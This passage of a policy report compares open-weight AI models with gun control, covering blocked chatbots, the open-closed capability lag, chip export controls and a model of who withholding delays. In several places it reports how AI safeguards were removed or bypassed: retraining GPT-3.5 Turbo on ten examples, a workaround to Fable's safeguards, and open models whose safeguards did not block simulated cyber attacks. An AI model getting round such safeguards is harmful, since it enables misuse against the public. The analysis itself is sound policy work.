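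The evidence on weapons supports only part of that reply. Australia's reforms probably reduced mass shootings, but the evidence that gun bans reduce homicide overall is much weaker. MacCarthy's argument about enforcement is better. He points out that people get open models from online libraries such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies are subject to American law, so a ban could confine a dangerous model to illicit channels that ordinary users would rarely use. He concedes that a ban wouldn't cover foreign companies and servers, and wants the United States to cooperate with China on those.

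In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, security analyst David Wroe uses a gun-rights slogan to argue against open access to capable AI models. He compares open access to giving all 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping the good ones outshoot the bad. But he grants that AI is "not just a weapon" and could help solve many of humanity's greatest problems.

Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, wants rules like those for weapons because governments can track and revoke guns but can't retract a released model. That difference is a good reason to be careful about releasing one, but it also means most of the usual tools of gun control would be useless after release.

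### Arguments from gun rights

Supporters of open-weight models have also adapted a gun-rights slogan. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post whose author is neutral on the issue, gives their version as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

Some gun-rights advocates oppose limits on AI on principle. According to Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, the amendment reflects the idea that "dangerous technology should be decentralized", and people should have the same rights to make, sell and own AI. Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, reads the amendment as part of a wider American belief in a right to use technology. She works for a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so she has a financial interest in that reading. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*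 describes open models as a way for activists to resist authoritarian governments, much as some gun owners see guns as a defence against tyranny.

Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues that regulation might delay advanced AI for a while, because it currently needs data centres that are about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But *The Authoritarian Mind* also argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that once people can develop advanced AI at home, a ban will fail as it has with 3D-printed guns. This supports temporary restrictions more than its author seems to intend, because a delay gives everyone else time to prepare.

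In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg also argues that wide access makes people safer, though he doesn't mention guns. He expects defenders to keep attackers in check because defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. The argument is more plausible for computer security than for guns, because a fix for a software flaw protects everyone who installs it, while one person's gun doesn't make other people less vulnerable to bullets. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents after the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

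Biology may be different. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Zuckerberg is less worried, but he too thinks governments should control harmful physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

### Why some people reject the comparison

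Critics mostly object that a model is far more general than a weapon. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a pen or a computer, will never cause harm. In *Politicians can’t change math* (2024), he described releasing a model as "giving someone a big math function". The recipient can change it, so the developer can't guarantee it will stay safe.

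Others compare AI models to text and software rather than weapons. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* compares releasing a model to publishing a handbook on how to set up a biology laboratory. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares model weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that universities could study only under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored when they copied the code. He says that attempts to control encryption and pirated music failed similarly. These cases show how hard it is to stop copying, but a government would probably try much harder to contain a model that could help someone start a pandemic than it did to contain pirated songs.

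Comparisons with nuclear weapons have other problems. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has far more uses, that governments can't restrict access to what is needed to build it, and that its strategic impact is more gradual. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a chokepoint.

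The closest weapons comparison for an open-weight model may be a blueprint for a 3D-printed gun. Both are files that people can copy almost for free and send abroad in seconds, but can use only with a suitable machine. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, but that hasn't always protected the people who share it. In a 2001 case, according to Lawfare, an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

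### Comparing the properties

| | Gun | Hosted model | Open-weight model | What this means for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Often hundreds of dollars | Users get no copy | Almost nothing | Price hardly limits how many people can have an open-weight model. |
| Durability | Decades | As long as the provider runs it | Indefinite | A file doesn't wear out, though it may become obsolete. |
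| Recall | Slow and partial | Possible within a day | Impossible | A provider can withdraw a model only if nobody else has the weights. |
| Visibility to inspectors | Low unless registered | High | Very low | A provider can look for misuse in users' requests, but nobody can monitor a private computer this way. |
| Inputs to make it | Metal and tools | Many advanced chips | Many advanced chips | Chips are a possible chokepoint for new models. |
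| Inputs to run it | Ammunition | An internet connection | Anything from a laptop to many servers | Large open-weight models are easier to restrict than small ones. |
| Lawful uses | Mainly hunting, sport, pest control and protection | Very many | Very many | Restrictions on AI can burden far more harmless users. |
| Crossing borders | Import or smuggling | Provider can block countries | A download | Customs officers can find guns but not downloads. |
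| Time until a better version | Often decades | Months | Months | A limit on one model soon matters less. |

Hosted models are easier to monitor than guns because the provider can see how people use them. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could help develop biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Krikorian (2026) objects in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The Claude case is a good counterexample, although a more careful person might well choose an open-weight model from the start.

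*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that training a model takes far more computing power than copying or using one. Restricting AI chips therefore limits the development of new models more than the spread or use of existing ones. The chips are concentrated in a few countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

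Open-weight models vary widely in the computers they need. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for the weights). Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. MacCarthy's plan to use cloud companies as a chokepoint could therefore work fairly well for a model of that size. But Krikorian notes that many of the two million open models on Hugging Face run on a laptop, and Muffett describes people running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers.

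Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. According to figures Gomes cites, the cost of matching GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. In a few years, a home computer may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs rented servers today.

Restrictions on AI are more harmful because the technology has so many lawful uses. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that start-ups, established companies, universities and public institutions can all build on open-weight models without training their own. Banning a popular model could disrupt the work of far more people than a stricter gun law affects in a place like New South Wales.

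### Who holds the copies

Users of a hosted model never receive a copy, so there are no copies in private hands to collect. The provider can withdraw the model without having to find users or persuade them to hand anything in.

Access to an AI model can be cut off quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. The company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone, although it disagreed with the order and served hundreds of millions of people. Canada, meanwhile, has spent more than six years trying to collect the rifles it banned in 2020. The models were back by 2 July (Kahn, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, 2026). This kind of control can also be blunt, since the order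 was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too.

A provider can sometimes suspend a model instead of withdrawing it completely. *AI Model Registries* (2024) points out that the provider can deny access until it has fixed a dangerous fault. But a model's safeguards can fail. The June order apparently followed a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic doubts that any company can make such safeguards perfect. OpenAI let customers retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed its safeguards by retraining it on ten examples for less than $0.20.

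Once a company releases a model's weights, it loses these options. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button". A licence can forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use even though the licence prohibited it.

The stock-and-flow equation for guns gives very different results for hosted and open-weight AI models. With a hosted model, the stock of copies in private hands stays at zero unless someone steals the weights. Copies of an open-weight model don't wear out, and the inflow of new ones can be enormous. Surrendering a copy hardly reduces the stock, because the owner can keep another.

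Suppose everyone who has a copy passes it to one new person each day. A single copy becomes more than a million in 20 days. If the police then deleted 99 per cent of the copies, the number would recover within a week, whereas the number of guns in the earlier example took about 34 years to recover from a buyback. Real copying would slow down as it ran out of new people who wanted the model, but by then anyone who wanted a copy would have one. The number of copies would then matter less than how many people had the computers, skill and wish to do harm with them.

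### How a model's danger changes

A rifle made in 1950 is about as deadly today as when it left the factory, and the invention of a better rifle doesn't change that. The danger of an AI model depends much more on what else is available:

added danger = harm people could do with this model − harm they could do without it

Access to a model adds less danger once a similar model is available elsewhere or defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year, and Astral Codex Ten puts the lead at about six months. Withholding a model with a six-month lead gives defenders enough time to fix the software flaws it can find if that takes three months, but not enough to develop and distribute a vaccine if that takes three years.

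A model can also become more dangerous after release. People may remove its safeguards, connect it to better tools or find uses that its developer never tested. A safety test before release is therefore an imperfect guide to how dangerous an open-weight model will be a year later.

### Which findings about weapons carry over

**Early action** should matter even more for AI than it does for weapons. Britain recovered most of its banned handguns after people had bought them, but no government could recover an open-weight model after people had downloaded it. Yet governments may well wait for a disaster, as they often do with guns. Astral Codex Ten expects the US government to ban open-weight models only after criminals have used one to do serious damage, and argues that the first attacks will probably be small enough to leave time to react. If the first attack is large instead, a ban could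 stop later releases but could not retrieve the model used in it.

**Casual users** should also respond to a ban on a model much as they do to gun laws. Many would give up if they had to search illegal sites for it, especially if a legal model were almost as good. But determined users would need only one working copy. Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Canadian gun owners made a similar complaint about the ban on their rifles.

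Substitutes may matter more for AI than for weapons because switching is easy. Gomes expects strict limits to push people towards foreign providers and models on private computers, where nobody can monitor them. A restriction could then make misuse harder to detect without reducing it much. This depends partly on how good the alternatives are.

A government needs cooperation to restrict an AI model, as it does to restrict guns, but from different people. Canada needed tens of thousands of gun owners and several provinces to cooperate with its buyback. To withdraw a hosted model, a government needs only the provider's cooperation. To ban an open-weight model, it would need help from model libraries, cloud companies and foreign governments, any of which could refuse or do as little as possible.

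We can learn little about AI models from the evidence on buybacks, amnesties and wear, because people can keep copies of a file indefinitely. Border checks can't stop a download, but they can stop some of the chips that developers need to train new models. Chip smugglers face some of the same risks as gun smugglers. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

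## Have limits on access to AI kept people from using it?

Limits on access to AI have delayed many people and made AI more expensive or awkward to use, but they have rarely kept it from people who wanted it badly. Chinese scientists appear to have used ChatGPT widely even though OpenAI didn't offer it in China. When a company doesn't release its best model's weights, an open-weight model usually catches up within three to seven months. American limits on chip exports have probably slowed Chinese developers, yet many American companies now rely on Chinese models.

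### Blocked services

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and the Chinese government restricts it too. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether such blocks kept scientists from using it. If they did, few papers from those countries should show signs of ChatGPT.

The researchers couldn't observe ChatGPT use directly, so they looked for traces of it in the abstracts of scientific papers. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, partly by words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". In tests, the classifier correctly identified 97 per cent of biomedical abstracts and 94 per cent of abstracts from computing, physics and other fields. They then ran it on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts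 them.

By August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, the classifier flagged about 12.6 per cent of preprints. The share was about 22 per cent for China and 11 per cent for countries with legal access. Some of these were false alarms, since the classifier also flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of preprints from before ChatGPT existed. But false alarms were no more common overall in the blocked countries, so they don't explain the gap.

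According to the paper's summary, use was 7.7 per cent higher in restricted countries, but the detailed results are in percentage points. Up to March 2024, use was 7.9 points higher in biomedical preprints and 2.2 points higher in other fields, after allowing for subject and month. In the first two months, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot of its kind, the gap was not significant in either group. Outside biomedicine, use in those months was about 2 points lower in restricted countries, which could reflect a short delay or chance.

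Scientists who struggle to write in English have more to gain from a tool that polishes it, so use in China might have been even higher without the block. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was blocked, with no significant gap in the first two months. This is a better comparison, but over 80 per cent of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, and Chinese scientists may have wanted the tool more than Korean scientists. The study is good evidence that the block failed to keep use low, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

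The study also covers only one profession and one early model. Scientists need to publish in English and may be unusually good at getting around a block, so they resemble determined users more than casual ones. Some of them may have used other chatbots after the first few months. Still, OpenAI was detecting so much traffic from China in 2024 that it added further blocks that July.

Italy is a cleaner test because its ban began suddenly and ended after four weeks. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 coders in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian coders' output fell by around half for two business days and then recovered, while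 more people looked for ways around the block.

That figure comes from one narrow measure. Coders who listed an employer or other organisation became half as likely to publish a software release on a given day, with the chance falling from about 2.4 to 1.2 per cent. Broader measures of their output didn't change significantly, and coders who listed no organisation showed no effect. A revised paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 coders and no longer found a general fall. Experienced coders did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced coders were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

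Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied all four weeks when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, instead of only the first few days, in *Beyond Code*. They compared coders in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, and found that the Italians' productivity fell by 6.4 per cent when they lost ChatGPT. The Italians also took up fewer new programming languages. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose at first and then fell back.

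The fall lasted for weeks, which would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had got round the ban, so the ban probably did stop many casual users. This is the best of the three studies because it covers a longer period, although that also left more time for something else to change in Italy but not in the other two countries.

The ban also gave the Italian authority leverage over OpenAI. The company responded to the privacy concerns, and ChatGPT returned at the end of April. A ban that doesn't stop every user may still get a company to change its product, as long as the company wants to come back.

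Governments have since blocked other chatbots, usually for a few weeks or only on official devices. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) counts 14 government bans on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek in 13 countries. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for several weeks because it could make sexually explicit fake images. At least nine countries have restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but only Italy and South Korea did so nationwide. Surfshark sells VPNs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count doesn't cover how many people kept using the chatbots after a ban.

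Interviews with Chinese university students give a better idea of how a block affects ordinary users. In *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), many students described their use of foreign chatbots as irregular or dependent on outside help. One lost access to ChatGPT after breaking up with a partner whose account they had shared. But all the students had used Chinese chatbots, such as Kimi and Doubao, so the block reduced their use of foreign AI without keeping them from AI altogether. A government that mainly wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens could consider that a success.

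Employers have also found bans hard to enforce. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This figure is a weak measure of compliance, since a leader would count towards it even if only one employee among thousands had broken the ban.

Hosting a model while keeping its weights private doesn't stop every dangerous user either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly with closed models like these.

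People get around regional blocks partly because the service still runs elsewhere, so someone in a blocked country can get access through a permitted one. That wasn't possible when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 after a US government order, because the models were no longer available in any country.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company that keeps its best model's weights private only delays others from getting something similar, until someone releases an open-weight model that is about as good. Researchers measure the delay by finding the first closed model that did as well on the same tests:

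lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

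The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

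The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. Unlike many real networks, these also had nobody defending them. AISI did little to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their lag behind the frontier may be slightly shorter than measured. The tests covered only cyber skills, and the lag could be longer or shorter in other fields, such as biology.

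Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker who has to wait five months for an open-weight model may therefore pay less than a fortieth as much for the same work. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests.

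Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a few days before its developer, Moonshot, was due to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models managed it for 20 of the flaws on average.

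Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. An attacker with a one-in-ten success rate would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but in a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders. In this preliminary assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of its attempts.

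Other researchers have found similar lags with different tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Others measured the lag in more general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averaged the lag over 18 tests, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index.

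| Published | Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research | Cyber attacks | 5.7 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

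The cyber lag doesn't seem to have narrowed since July. Epoch AI's figure is at the top of AISI's range, though Epoch used different tests and based some scores on only a few of them.

A short-term trend can also mislead. In June, Dborin showed that extending the trend on one popular index would bring the lag to zero on 3 December 2026, but pointed out that the average over 18 tests was almost flat. On 3 December, Raschka found on a related index that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights a month earlier.

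A constant lag can hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months and open-weight models are L months behind. Closed models can then complete tasks longer by a factor of:

ratio = 2^(L ÷ D)

Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months, so closed models could complete tasks about twice as long. If the length doubled every three months instead and the lag stayed the same, closed models could complete tasks nearly four times as long as open-weight models could.

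Published scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are in practice. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. Measuring the lag from a closed model's public release may also understate it, because the developer may have had a model that good for some time before then.

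The lag helps defenders only if their fixes reach users quickly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model gains some of the same abilities. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that US federal investigators identified Chinese developers who had used false accounts to collect answers from American models. Nobody has established how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. If much of it does, a provider that detects and blocks large-scale copying could lengthen the lag without changing who else may use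 its model.

### Chips

The chips that developers need to train new models are a better point of control than the models themselves. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China.

The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from making strong models. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023. That lag is consistent with the controls having slowed Chinese developers down, but no one can observe how they would have done with as many chips as they wanted.

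Other things matter besides chips. Amazon can buy advanced chips freely, but its model Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, is about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that Chinese developers are ahead overall, because the best American developers keep their weights private.

Smuggling can matter even when the quantities are small by national standards. The network that American authorities broke up had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. One smuggling network could therefore supply enough chips to train a strong model, though a frontier model today would probably need many more.

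American officials have accused Chinese companies of using restricted chips. In April 2025 a House committee said DeepSeek's model appeared to run on them, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's export instructions "to the letter". In July 2026 the White House's science and technology director made a similar accusation about Moonshot, the House Committee on Homeland Security reported. These accusations suggest enforcement is imperfect, but they don't reliably measure how many chips get past the restrictions.

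Gomes notes that instead of smuggling chips, developers can buy ones the controls don't cover, rent computing power from a cloud company or use a larger number of weaker chips. Some of these options are legal, but they tend to be slower or more expensive, so the controls can slow a developer down even when they don't stop it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against renting Chinese companies remote access to restricted chips, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It is too early to tell how much difference the rule makes.

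Hardware also limits who can run a model after downloading it. To respond at a useful speed, a large model normally needs all its weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. A rough minimum is:

accelerators needed = size of the weights ÷ memory per accelerator

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so loading them takes at least 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and serving many people at once takes more accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerators. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have far more memory each, are enough for light use.

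People with less hardware have to use smaller models, which are further behind the frontier. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Someone who runs a model privately at home is therefore much more than four months behind.

But people can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware. Many companies run such models on their own servers and charge low prices per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The need for dozens of accelerators therefore mostly limits private, unmonitored use, and that limit weakens as running a model gets cheaper.

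### Chinese models in American companies

Using Chinese open-weight models is generally legal in the United States, so most people who use them there don't need to evade anything. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use them. Airbnb had built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, Yeni Şafak reports. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from Moonshot.

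*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American token traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the House report, such data could greatly understate how common these models are, because it doesn't cover models that companies run on their own computers.

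The OpenRouter figure could also overstate how much American companies depend on open-weight models. People who use a service for switching between models may be unusually keen to find cheap ones. Closed models took 96 per cent of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's findings that open-weight models led on tokens but not on the number of requests, and that 73 per cent of large companies had adopted closed models and 57 per cent open ones. Many of these companies evidently use both.

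Chinese models appeal to companies in large part because they cost less. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies can also retrain an open-weight model on their own data, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models were less flexible. The House Committee on Homeland Security worried in July that American companies and cyber defenders might have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. American developers may have helped create demand for Chinese models by keeping their best weights private.

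The report's main proposals would limit use by organisations the government can easily regulate. They would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A federal order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. These rules are easier to enforce than a ban on downloads because agencies control their own computers and contractors could lose business, but they would not stop a criminal from running a model privately.

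The threat of restrictions may already be changing what companies do. Mint reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, since its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models.

The Chinese government could do more than Congress to reduce the supply. In July it was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the best new open-weight models would probably be American ones, which are now about six months behind the frontier, compared with about three months for the Chinese models. American companies could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

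## Who is delayed when a capable model is withheld?

Withholding a capable AI model mostly delays people who have no other way to get something similar. Some are amateurs who would misuse it, and governments want to delay them. Others are hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers who would use it to protect themselves. A spy agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, so it could easily be delayed less than people without those options. Nobody has measured these delays well, and the case for withholding a model depends heavily on guesses about them.

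### Three groups and their substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the problem in equations and divides the potential users of a withheld model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunists misuse a model only if access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many separate organisations and programmers who would use it to find and fix weaknesses.

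Adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate. The rate combines every route open to the group, including theft, distillation, buying access through a middleman and waiting for a competitor to release something similar. If the rate is λ a year:

average wait in years = 1 ÷ λ

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−λt)

Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once. A group's gain from release is therefore the model's full usefulness to that group, multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute.

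Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the position after one year if the model is equally useful to both groups.

| | Assumed rate per year | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Share of the full gain that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
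| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

After two years, release would add 15 per cent for adversaries and 25 per cent for defenders, because more of both groups would already have found a substitute.

Restriction gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey measures this by adding up the time each group has the capability, with later years counting for less. At the assumed rates of finding substitutes, adversaries keep 73 per cent of the value of having the model from the first day, and defenders keep 67 per cent. Defenders would have the advantage if they were faster, for example at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries. After a year, release would then add 82 per cent of the full gain for adversaries and only 22 per cent for defenders.

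The result also changes if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's fuller example, the model is about 16 per cent more useful to adversaries than to defenders. Release then helps adversaries more than defenders for roughly the first seven months, and helps defenders more after that.

### Why faster adversaries don't settle the question

Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding the model may still be better. Suppose that defenders could prevent as much harm with the model as adversaries could cause with it. After a year, release has added 11 percentage points more for defenders than for adversaries, but it has also given opportunists nearly the full gain. If opportunists could do more than about a ninth as much harm with the model as adversaries could, release would cause more harm than it prevented. This comparison leaves out other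 benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, and the disadvantage that a released model cannot be recalled.

Commey then compared four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to chosen defenders before the public, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with few restrictions. Under the main assumptions, giving the model to defenders first did best, but only slightly better than releasing the weights with safeguards. Determined users can remove those safeguards, though they may still deter casual users.

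The ranking of the policies changes easily with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping control was best in 18 per cent of them. That share was 8 per cent when the assumptions varied within narrower ranges and 32 per cent within wider ones. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to test, so they don't give the probability that a policy is best.

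Harm by opportunists affected the choice more than the speed of adversaries did. Keeping control was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38 per cent when it was in the highest. The share fell from 25 per cent when adversaries were in the slowest quarter of their range to 13 per cent when they were in the fastest. On these assumptions, the number of amateurs a release would enable matters more than China and other powerful rivals, though arguments about withholding a model tend to focus on those rivals.

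### What nobody has measured

The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are assumptions. Commey lists six things that a real decision would require and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that works and is in place
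- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider access produces, and whether attack or defence is cheaper
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defence, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence to themselves

The lag between closed and open-weight models, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber skills, measures when a substitute exists. A small hospital may need much longer to find the hardware and staff to use it, so the lag doesn't show how long each group waits. Still, it suggests that Commey's rates could be too low. A group with an average wait of six months has a rate of 2 a year, and after a year release would add only 14 per cent of the full gain for that group.

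### Giving defenders a head start

In a defender-first release, the developer gives a model to chosen defenders before the public gets it. This produces a real head start only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of that as:

chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × T))

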